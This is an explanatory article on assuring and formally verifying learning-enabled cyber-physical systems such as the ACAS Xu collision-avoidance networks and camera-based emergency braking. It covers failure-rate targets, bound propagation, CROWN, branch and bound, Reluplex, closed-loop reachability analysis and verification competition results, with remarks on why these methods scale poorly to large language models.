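# Assurance and testing of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, and where the methods fail on large language models

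## What is being assured, and how safe it must be

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process, such as a car, an aircraft or an insulin pump. For decades engineers wrote all of that software by hand, but increasingly they produce part of it by training, which means adjusting the numbers inside a program until its outputs match a large set of examples. A part produced this way is called a learning-enabled component. It is usually a neural network, and the adjusted numbers are its parameters. *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models* (Zheng, Mok and colleagues, 2024) gives perception and planning in self-driving cars as the typical cases. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) discusses vehicles and robots that also contain foundation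 models, which are large models trained on broad data. Language models are the main kind of foundation model.

Assurance means justifying a claim that a learning-enabled cyber-physical system will fail dangerously no more often than a stated rate. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) welcomes the many efforts to make AI more reliable but denies that they amount to assurance, because improving a system does not by itself give anyone good reason to believe that its failures stay under a bound.

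### Two machines

The first running example is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its seven inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees a second), or strong left or strong right (3 degrees a second).

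ACAS Xu began as a table of 600 million numbers that took up more than 2 gigabytes. Its designers used a probabilistic model of encounters between two aircraft to compute a score for every advisory in each of 120 million situations. Computers certified for use in aircraft are old and expensive to replace, and a system under 120 megabytes would have suited them better. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore trained a network to reproduce the table's scores, which reduced the storage to 2.4 megabytes. Their first network was fifty times slower than looking up the table, so they split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. This left each network with five inputs.

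In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of networks let two aircraft come dangerously close in about 1.45 cases out of 10,000, against 1.47 for the table. That gap is too small to build anything on, but the compression had evidently not cost any safety in simulation. (The networks did reverse the direction of their advice somewhat more often.)

The second, more familiar example is an emergency braking system that uses a camera. A network picks out people and vehicles in each image, and conventional software applies the brakes if the car is about to hit one of them. Some braking systems on sale use other sensors or no learning, but the camera version is more instructive here. Bloomfield and Rushby reported in 2025 that a US rule will make automatic emergency braking standard on passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association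 in which existing systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

That result shows why engineers specify a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it should work. For the brake, these might be paved roads, a certain range of speeds, and daylight or street lighting. For ACAS Xu, they are ranges for a few numbers. A safety claim holds only inside the domain, so narrowing the domain makes the claim easier to support but less useful.

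Inside the domain, engineers need a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, so that they can check the system against it. Writing one for ACAS Xu is fairly easy. Once somebody defines "near" and "from the left", the rule "If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn" becomes a statement about five input numbers and five output scores. Writing one for the braking system is harder. A driver can understand "Brake if a person is in the car's path", but the network receives pixels, and nobody has a formula that separates the pixel patterns that show a person from those that do not. Zheng, Ruchkin and their co-authors make the general point that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, while the network works on something else.

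The crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in March 2018 is an example of this gap. The car's sensors detected a woman walking a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then switched between the two, then a bicycle, then unknown, then a bicycle again, and it never established where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby blame in particular a poor scheme for combining the sensors, and better ones have since replaced it. But a specification would still have had to define the correct label for a person pushing a bicycle, or else require the car to slow down whatever the label.

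Verification checks that the system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification is the right one. If engineers prove that the car brakes at full force whenever a person stands within its stopping distance, they have verified the system. But if full force on an icy road makes the car spin, the validation was at fault, and further proof about the software would not have revealed it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate. Validation rests on assumptions about the world that may be wrong or incomplete, so it cannot reach the same accuracy.

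### Thirteen thousand parameters, and a trillion

The ACAS Xu networks have become a standard test case for research on verification, and *MUC-G4* still used them in 2025. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a well-known tool for proving properties of neural networks, describes the version that most of this research uses, and *MUC-G4* (2025) gives the same dimensions. Each of the 45 networks has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and, in between, 300 neurons in 6 hidden layers, which makes 50 to a layer. (The 2018 version was slightly smaller, with 45 to a layer.)

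A neuron in such a network does very little. It multiplies each number that arrives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The output neurons skip that last step. The weights and biases are the parameters, so counting them is a matter of multiplication:

- from the inputs to the first hidden layer: 5 × 50 weights + 50 biases = 300
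- between the six hidden layers, five times over: 5 × (50 × 50 weights + 50 biases) = 12,750
- from the last hidden layer to the outputs: 50 × 5 weights + 5 biases = 255

That comes to 13,305 parameters for one network and just under 600,000 for all 45.

In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the parameters of Mistral Large 4, a language model it describes as having one trillion parameters. The technical documentation puts the total at about 1,050 billion, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. That is roughly 79 million times 13,305.

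The ratio needs qualifying because Mistral Large 4 uses only some of its parameters at each step. It is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into parallel sub-networks and runs only a few of them at a time. news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, citing the model's documentation, reports 128 experts, of which four run at each step together with one that always runs, so about 52 billion parameters are active. Gerke's *Large 4* reported 49 billion when Mistral had released only a preview. On either figure, the active part is between 3.6 million and 4 million times the size of one ACAS Xu network. Because the choice of experts changes from step to step, a proof about the model's behaviour in general would have to account for all of them.

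### How rare a failure has to be

For commercial aircraft, American regulators want a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole working life of all the aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the failure rate this implies. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the fleet flies up to about 1.5 billion hours. Expecting no catastrophic failure in that time requires a rate of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

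The rate applies to the aircraft as a whole rather than to every component. Julian and colleagues measured 1.45 dangerous approaches per 10,000 encounters, in simulations consisting only of encounters, so their figure can't be compared directly with one in a billion per flight hour. The rate per flight hour would depend on how often aircraft have such encounters and on what other safeguards there are against a collision.

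Proposed safety targets for self-driving cars vary, and none is settled. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. A car that was ten times safer would have about one, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at around 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 30 miles an hour. (The calculation gives nearer 3 × 10⁻⁸, but a factor of three matters little here.) They doubt that the public would accept this rate. Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, said that Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore find it plausible that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, which is between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per hour. That is about as strict as the target for aircraft, or stricter.

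The aircraft figure deserves more weight than the car figure because regulators have certified aircraft against it and the safety record supports their decisions. The stricter figures for cars are guesses about how people will react to accidents. There is even less evidence for setting a figure for general-purpose AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest 10⁻¹² for systems that might threaten human existence, but they call all such allocations speculative and say the risks of AI applications need more analysis before anyone can place them on the scale.

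### Designs that engineers can read, and components without one

Aircraft reached one in a billion mainly because engineers understand what they have built. Testing alone would have taken on the order of a billion hours.

Engineers start with hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm. They use these to derive requirements for what the system must bring about in the world, then derive software specifications from the requirements and write code to meet the specifications. They can then check whether the specifications deliver the requirements, whether the code meets the specifications, and whether the code contains anything that no requirement calls for, such as unused parts of a software library, that could do harm. In a hand-written braking controller, an engineer can point to the line that computes the stopping distance, the formula behind it, and the requirement that made the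 formula necessary. If every line can be justified in this way, engineers have grounds to believe that the software contains few or no faults and will therefore seldom fail. Testing then provides further evidence for that belief.

A learned component breaks this chain at the code. Even if the requirements are excellent and the training program has no errors, the component's behaviour comes from parameters that no engineer chose. Training starts with random numbers and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on the examples, so no one can look up why a parameter has the value it does. Bloomfield and Rushby say we can only hope that a network that is right on its training examples will be right on similar ones, and that there are no strong methods to guarantee this.

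ACAS Xu makes the contrast unusually clear because the same advice exists as both a table and a neural network. Each number in the table applies to one situation and one advisory, so an engineer can inspect an entry and change it without affecting the advice anywhere else. Julian and colleagues tried to speed up their first, large network by deleting its smallest weights a few at a time and retraining it after each round. Once 60 per cent of the connections were gone, the errors had doubled, and the changes in advice were scattered over the whole range of encounters. Retraining will have caused some of the scattering, but Julian and colleagues expected the effect because a change in an early layer can alter every value in the layers after it.

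Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in matching groups of neurons to recognisable concepts, but judge it to be some way short of what assurance needs. The problem has little to do with size. One ACAS Xu network would fill 27 pages at 500 numbers to a page, and an engineer could read them all in an afternoon without learning anything more about when the aircraft will turn left.

Engineers have developed four views of how to justify trust in a learned component, since they can't do so by reading it. One is to prove properties of the network, which is a mathematical function, so a computer may be able to establish facts about it that no reader could. Another is to test the whole machine, on the road or in simulation, and look for failures or count them. A third is to guard the network rather than trust it, using a simpler component that takes over when something goes wrong. The last is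 to argue for safety in a structured document that ties the claim to many kinds of evidence. Few engineers hold only one of these views. Bloomfield and Rushby, for instance, favour guards and want a written argument to justify them.

All four views were developed for machines with a limited job. Language models differ from those machines in both size and range of uses, and people who say that the methods fail on language models often do not say which difference they mean. Zheng, Ruchkin and their co-authors distinguish the two when they write that formal verification of large foundation models faces "severe scalability and specification challenges". The scalability challenge comes from the trillion parameters, and the specification challenge from the range of uses. Mistral offers Large 4 as a single model for following instructions, reasoning and carrying out tasks as an agent, in more than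 160 languages, and there is no list of five permitted outputs for all of those uses.

Large size and the lack of a full specification can occur separately. A trillion-parameter model that only chose among the five ACAS Xu advisories would have a short specification, while the braking system's camera network is far smaller and still lacks a full one. A proof about a network has to account for its parameters, but a road test needs only the system's inputs and outputs. Each method may therefore fail on a language model for a different reason, whether the model's size, its open-ended use, or both.

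## The view that the network itself should be proved correct

Researchers who verify neural networks point out that a test checks only one of the infinitely many inputs a network accepts. The ACAS Xu lookup table had a finite number of entries, but the networks that replaced it also give an answer for every distance, angle and speed between those entries. Earlier work towards certifying the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Guy Katz and his co-authors argue in *Reluplex* that no number of simulations can show that there are no faults between the simulated points.

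A proof covers a whole region of inputs, which is most attractive for failures that must be very rare, where testing alone would take far too long. If a proof shows that the network never gives a certain wrong advisory anywhere in a region, engineers don't have to estimate how often aircraft enter that region or which of its points they pass through. If the property is false, the search for a proof can find an input that violates it, which engineers can then use to retrain the network.

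### A claim about every input

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out the problem in its standard form. A network is a function f that turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers f(x). An engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a property ψ that the outputs should have. The verifier, which is the program that looks for a proof, has to decide whether

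for all x in X, f(x) has the property ψ.

In practice verifiers work on the opposite statement, known as the dual problem:

there is an x in X for which f(x) lacks the property ψ.

An input of this kind is a counterexample. If the verifier finds one, the property is false. If it establishes that there are none, it has proved the property. (Verifiers report these results as "SAT", for satisfiable, and "UNSAT", so "UNSAT" is the good news.)

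For ACAS Xu, X is a range for each of the five inputs. For a camera network such as the braking system's, which lacks a full specification, researchers usually fall back on a property called local robustness. They take one photograph that the network labels correctly, let X be all the images that differ from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, and try to prove that the network gives every image in X the same label. A successful proof covers only that photograph and those small variations of it.

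A very small network is enough to show how verifiers work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons. One neuron receives the total a = x1 + x2 and the other receives b = x1 − x2. Like the neurons in ACAS Xu, each replaces a negative total with zero, an operation that engineers call the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and write as ReLU(a) = max(0, a). The network's output is the sum of the two:

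y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. A tester might try x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which gives y = 1 + 1 = 2, then x1 = x2 = 1, which gives y = 2 + 0 = 2. A thousand more tests would give no value above 2. The tester would rightly suspect that the property holds but would still not have proved it.

### Limits on the output

The cheapest way to say something about every input is to work out limits for each neuron in turn, starting from the limits on the inputs. This is interval bound propagation:

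- The total a is at least −1 − 1 = −2 and at most 1 + 1 = 2. The same limits hold for b.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each neuron outputs something between 0 and 2.
- The output y is therefore between 0 and 4.

The limit of 4 is correct, but it is above 2.5, so it proves nothing. It is also much too high, because interval bounds treat a and b as independent although both depend on x2. For a to reach 2, x2 has to be 1, and for b to reach 2, x2 has to be −1, so a and b cannot both reach 2 at the same time.

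This error builds up from layer to layer in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured it when they replaced a tighter method with interval bounds for some of the neurons inside a network to save memory. The output bounds moved by between 2 and 6 in four-layer networks, and by 750 or more in a six-layer one.

The tighter method is CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. ReLU gets in the way of this because its graph has a bend at zero, so CROWN encloses the graph between straight lines. Between a = −2 and a = 2, the graph of ReLU runs flat along zero and then climbs to 2. A straight line from the first end of that graph to the last never passes below it. For a neuron whose total lies between l and u, with zero somewhere in between,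 the line is u/(u − l) × (a − l), which here is 2/4 × (a + 2), or a/2 + 1. The calculation then runs backwards from the output to the inputs:

- Replace each ReLU with its upper line: y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = (a + b)/2 + 2.
- Write a and b in terms of the inputs: a + b = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, so y ≤ x1 + 2.
- Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3.

The improvement from 4 to 3 comes from the second step, where x2 cancels out. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution one layer at a time until only the inputs remain. A neuron that counts negatively towards the output needs a line below its graph instead of above. If a neuron's total cannot change sign, its graph has no bend in that range and needs no approximation. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to compute limits for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

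However, 3 is above 2.5. The remaining error comes from the straight lines. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both totals are 1 and both neurons output 1, but the value of each line is 1.5. The two errors of 0.5 add up to the difference between 3 and 2.

CROWN can use any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 as the line below a neuron's graph. The choice doesn't affect the upper limit on y here, because both neurons count positively, but it changes the lower limit. With a slope of 1/2 for both neurons, y is at least a/2 + b/2 = x1, so the lower limit is −1. With a slope of 0, the lower limit is 0, which is the true minimum. An older method, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Letting the two slopes differ allowed Zhang and colleagues to certify networks against disturbances up to 26 per cent larger. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes at all the neurons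 together in small steps, much as training improves a network's parameters.

### Splitting the problem into cases

No choice of slopes will bring the upper limit in the example below 3. The way forward is to remove the bends. If a is known to be positive or zero, then ReLU(a) is simply a, and if a is negative or zero, ReLU(a) is 0. Either way the graph is straight and needs no approximation. A verifier can therefore split the problem in two at a neuron, compute limits for each half, and split again wherever the limits are still too loose. This is branch and bound. In the example it goes as follows:

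- Suppose a ≤ 0. Then y = ReLU(b), which is at most 2. That is below 2.5, so this case is finished.
- Suppose a ≥ 0. Then y = a + ReLU(b), and with the upper line for b, y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. This can be as high as 3, so the verifier splits on b as well.
- Suppose a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. Then y = a + b = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- Suppose a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0. Then y = a = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.

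The output is at most 2 in every case, so the property holds, and since the output reached 2 in the tests, 2 is the true maximum. If the property had been that y never exceeds 1.5, no amount of splitting could have proved it, and the search would have ended with a counterexample such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

Two neurons have four combinations of signs, but this proof needed only three final cases because the limit for a ≤ 0 was low enough without splitting on b. With 300 neurons, as in an ACAS Xu network, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier can succeed only if its limits settle nearly all of them without checking each one. Good limits and good splitting therefore depend on each other, and the strongest current tools combine the two. One of them, α,β-CROWN, builds the conditions of each case into the CROWN calculation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this lets a graphics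 processor work through thousands of cases at the same time.

All of these methods are sound, meaning that they never certify a false property, at least in exact arithmetic. Interval bounds and CROWN are incomplete because they may return "unknown" even when the property is true, as both did in the example. An "unknown" is not evidence against the network. Branch and bound makes a verifier complete, meaning that it will either prove the property or find a counterexample if given enough time. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

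An annual competition for verifiers gives a rough idea of how much completeness helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The gap exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has results on fewer groups of problems. Still, linear bounds alone were enough for the 544 properties it proved.

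### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Complete verification of a network meant for a real machine began before CROWN, with *Reluplex*, which Katz and four colleagues at Stanford published in 2017. Two of those colleagues, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on the ACAS Xu networks. Before *Reluplex*, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, for instance with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

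Their program extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Simplex starts with trial values, some of which break their limits, and repairs them one at a time. It cannot represent a ReLU, which is not linear. Katz and his colleagues therefore gave each neuron two variables, one for the total it receives and one for the number it passes on, and allowed the pair to violate the ReLU relation temporarily. The program repairs broken limits first, then pairs that violate the relation. It splits the problem according to the sign of a neuron's total only after it has tried to repair that neuron's pair five times.

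In the worked example, the program would look for inputs that make y greater than 2.5. It might start by letting the neurons pass on 2 and 0.6. To pass on 2, the first neuron needs a to be 2, which forces x1 = x2 = 1. But then b is 0, and the second neuron cannot pass on 0.6. Raising b to 0.6 lowers a to 1.4 at most, so a no longer matches the first neuron's output of 2. No repair can satisfy both neurons, so the program eventually splits the problem into cases, each of which contradicts the requirement that y exceed 2.5. On real networks, delaying the splits saves a lot of work. Katz and his colleagues often found that once they had split on about 10 per cent of the neurons, the tightened limits fixed the signs of all the rest.

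In the first comparison, Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers had up to four hours for each of eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. The best of the other solvers answered three.

They then checked ten properties that engineers would want the system to have. Some apply to nearly all of the 45 networks and some to only one. For every network, the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

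| Property | Outcome by network | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 proofs | 8 hours |
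| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 proofs | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proof | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proof | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timeout | no answer |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 counterexample | 11 hours |
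| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proof | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proof | 5.5 hours |

That makes 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts, for a little over ten days of computing on the questions that the program settled.

The counterexamples are less serious than their number suggests. The 35 for property 2 arose because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and his colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable, so the fault was in the specification rather than the networks. The counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, which retraining was meant to remove, but simulations had already shown it. The proofs are the stronger argument for the method, since no simulation could have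 produced them.

A proof's value depends on the region it covers, and the formal version of Property 5 covers a narrower region than its informal wording suggests. "Near" means between 250 and 400 feet. The intruder must be between about 11 and 23 degrees to the left of the aircraft's nose, and its heading must be within 0.3 degrees of the opposite of the aircraft's own. The proof also covers only one of the 45 networks. Property 7 allowed every direction, every heading and any distance up to 11 miles, but the program ran out of time on it. None of the ten properties states that the aircraft will miss the intruder, which also depends on how both aircraft move.

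Verifiers have become much faster since then. The 2026 competition still includes the ten properties, now as 186 combinations of property and network, and Ladner and colleagues allow a verifier 116 seconds for each, or six hours for the whole set. They note that the original times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. The 116 seconds are only a limit, so they don't show that any tool settles all 186. The speedup is also partly due to hardware, since most entrants now use graphics processors. Still, researchers clearly no longer consider the ACAS Xu networks difficult. One group contributed problems made by rewriting the networks from older ones, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function but have more neurons of undecided sign. The group considered many of the established problems either too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart.

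### Proofs and rounding

A mathematical proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so a proof that the sum is at most 0.3 does not hold on the machine. Rounding can make the verifier compute incorrect limits. It can also make the network on board the aircraft behave slightly differently from the function in the proof.

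Checking a large network can take millions of simplex steps, and exact fractions would have made each step at least ten times slower, so Katz and his colleagues used rounded arithmetic. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and went back to the original equations if it exceeded one millionth. Most runs needed this reset no more than twice. *Reluplex* states that these precautions do not guarantee soundness, so the 130 proofs are, strictly speaking, very good evidence that the properties hold rather than a guarantee.

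The simplest way to deal with rounding error is to leave a margin. In the worked example the true maximum is 2 and the permitted maximum is 2.5, and the rounding error in two additions and a subtraction could not plausibly reach 0.5. An engineer who needs an output below 2.5 can ask for a proof that it stays below 2.4. Someone still has to show that the rounding error in a network with many layers is smaller than the margin, but that is much easier than removing the error.

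Verifiers can also round cautiously, moving lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research centre CEA-List, remains sound under rounding on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. They do not make that claim for graphics processors, on which much of the recent gain in speed depends.

Counterexamples should be easier to check, because anyone can run the network on the input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers ignored the output a tool gave and recomputed it from the input. A wrong answer lost a tool 150 points, and a right one earned 10. But the competition had always allowed a small tolerance for rounding, which meant that a counterexample could be accepted even when the property was true. Suppose the property in the worked example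 is that y never exceeds 2, which is true. A tool submits x1 = 1.00005 and x2 = 0, for which y is 2.0001. The input lies just outside the permitted range, but it would pass with a tolerance of 0.0001. If another tool had proved the property, the organisers would have to call both answers correct.

In 2026 the organisers, Ladner and colleagues, changed the rule. They now require the input to lie exactly within the specified region, and they run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample stands, and any tool that claimed a proof was wrong. If the output breaks the property only when the organisers allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but its answer does not count against tools that claimed a proof. This closes the loophole in the example, but the organisers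 acknowledge that rounding is still a problem, because their own run of the network also rounds, and a case extremely close to the boundary could produce the opposite result on a different computer.

Rounding matters in such borderline cases, and a sensible margin keeps most safety properties away from them. Ordinary programming errors in the verifier are probably the greater danger, since a margin does not protect against them. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. They recorded none for the runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. To catch such errors, the competition includes some problems whose answers the organisers already know and others whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find.

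A better safeguard would be for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program could check every step. In 2017, Katz and his colleagues named this as a possible next step. Requiring such proofs is still a long-term goal for the competition's organisers.

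## The view that the proof must include the physical machine

Control engineers consider proofs about the network alone incomplete. Proofs of the ten ACAS Xu properties, for example, do not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid the intruder. A network could satisfy all ten and still alternate between advising left and right turns until the two aircraft collided.

The aim is to keep the machine out of danger, and danger is usually easy to define in terms of positions and speeds. "The car never hits the obstacle" is a usable specification for a braking system, even though nobody can write a full one for its camera network. Control researchers therefore want a proof that covers the network and the physics together over time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach, combining a controller that acts at intervals with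 a continuous physical process. Zheng and colleagues likewise hold that a proved property of a model has practical value only when somebody connects it to the requirements of the whole system.

### One control period at a time

Engineers call the physical part of such a system the plant. The network reads the state of the plant and issues a command, the plant moves, and the network reads the new state, so the two form a closed loop. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from given starting states. If that set contains no dangerous states, no run from those starting states can reach one.

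Weiming Xiang and Taylor Johnson described an early version of the procedure in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018). For a braking car it goes as follows:

1. Choose a set of starting states, such as every distance from 50 to 51 metres combined with every speed from 10 to 10.5 metres a second.
2. Use bound propagation or a similar method to compute a set that contains every command the network can give in those states.
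3. Put that set of commands into the plant's equations and compute all the states the car could pass through during one control period, for instance a twentieth of a second.
4. Check that none of them is dangerous, then take the states at the end of the period as the new starting set and repeat.

A hundred rounds of this cover five seconds. If a new set lies entirely inside an earlier one, the car can never leave the states already covered, so the proof holds for all later times.

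### Why the sets grow

Suppose a car is up to 1 metre to either side of the centre of its lane, and in each period its controller moves it back by half its distance from the centre. After one period the car is within half a metre of the centre. A program that stores only the limits of each quantity records the position as between −1 and 1 and the correction as between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two gives −1.5 to 1.5. After ten periods the computed set extends 58 metres to either side, while the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

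The program has not kept track of the fact that a car on the left always gets a correction to the right. If it writes the position as s and the correction as −s/2, the sum is s/2 and the error disappears, just as x2 cancelled out in the CROWN calculation. *POLAR-Express* (2023) treats tracking these dependencies as necessary for tight results, both around the loop and from one time step to the next.

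Using boxes to enclose sets of states causes a second error. If the plant turns a square set of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result has twice the area. Eight such turns bring the true set back to where it started, but the computed box then has 256 times its area. Researchers call this the wrapping effect, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) attributes rapidly compounding errors to it.

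Better shapes reduce both errors:

- A zonotope is a centre plus a list of arrows, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. To rotate or stretch the set, a program only has to rotate or stretch the centre and the arrows, which is cheap and adds no error. But a zonotope is always symmetrical about its centre, so it cannot exactly represent a set that a ReLU has cut off at zero.
- A star set has the same centre and arrows, and also allows linear conditions on the multipliers, such as "the first plus the second is at most 1". It can represent the cut exactly. In return, the program has to solve a small optimisation problem whenever it needs the limits of the set.
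- A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for the remaining error. It can follow curves, which suits plants whose equations contain sines and squares, but the polynomials get expensive as the number of variables grows.

None of these shapes stays exact for long when the plant is nonlinear. Programs also have to simplify their sets occasionally to keep them manageable. Every simplification adds states that the machine cannot reach, and the calculation for the next period starts from those states too.

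### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH, an annual workshop on verifying physical systems, holds a friendly competition with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks. The systems range from a pendulum, whose state is two numbers, to an airplane and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), whose states are twelve numbers each. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. For some of the benchmarks, the table gives the time each tool took to prove that the controller met its requirement. A dash means the tool reported no proof.

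| Benchmark | Numbers in the state | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Simple car model | 4 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s | – |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | – | 67 s | 825 s | – |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | – | – |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
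| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | – |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 227 s (smaller starting set) | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | – | – | – |

The cruise-control proof is a successful example. It shows that if the car ahead brakes suddenly, the gap never falls below a safe distance, which depends on the following car's speed, during the next five seconds. The result holds for every starting position and speed in a small range.

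The size of the state explains only some of the failures. The cart-pole system has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so error can build up over 500 steps. CORA succeeded only after its developers cut the starting range of each variable to 40 per cent of its original size. In the docking benchmark, simulated spacecraft behaved well, but the set of states CORA computed grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, a speed limit that varies nonlinearly with distance. Training a controller on whole sets of states instead of single points can help. It reduced CORA's time for the navigation controller from 412 seconds to 2.3.

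One benchmark is a system, related to ACAS Xu, that advises pilots to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder, already descending, and must stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. For an initial descent of 19.5 feet a second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it does in under a third of a second. At 22.5 feet a second, they proved it for a pilot who responds moderately but found a violation for one who always picks the response that brings the aircraft closer. At 25.5 and 28.5, they found violations for both pilots. A proof about the networks alone could not have given any of these results, because they also depend on how the aircraft moves. At 28.5 feet a second, even the hardest permitted pull-up would leave the two aircraft less than 100 feet apart after two seconds, so no advice from the networks could have prevented a violation.

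The organisers had used the same benchmarks and hardware in 2025, when a fifth tool, NNV, also took part (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). A year later, Sasaki and colleagues found the list of solved and unsolved problems essentially unchanged, although JuliaReach had cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. This suggests that the field's tools became faster that year but could solve hardly any new problems.

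CLIPPER, a newer tool presented in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), may do better. It treats the network and the plant as a single graph and applies branch and bound to both, splitting either on a neuron or on the range of a state. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on simplified versions of the 2025 problems in which time advances in discrete steps, so a proof does not cover the moments between steps. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that appear to hold, more than any rival, but failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. It also reports its sets as boxes. On the simple car model, where the set of states rotates as the car turns, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason.

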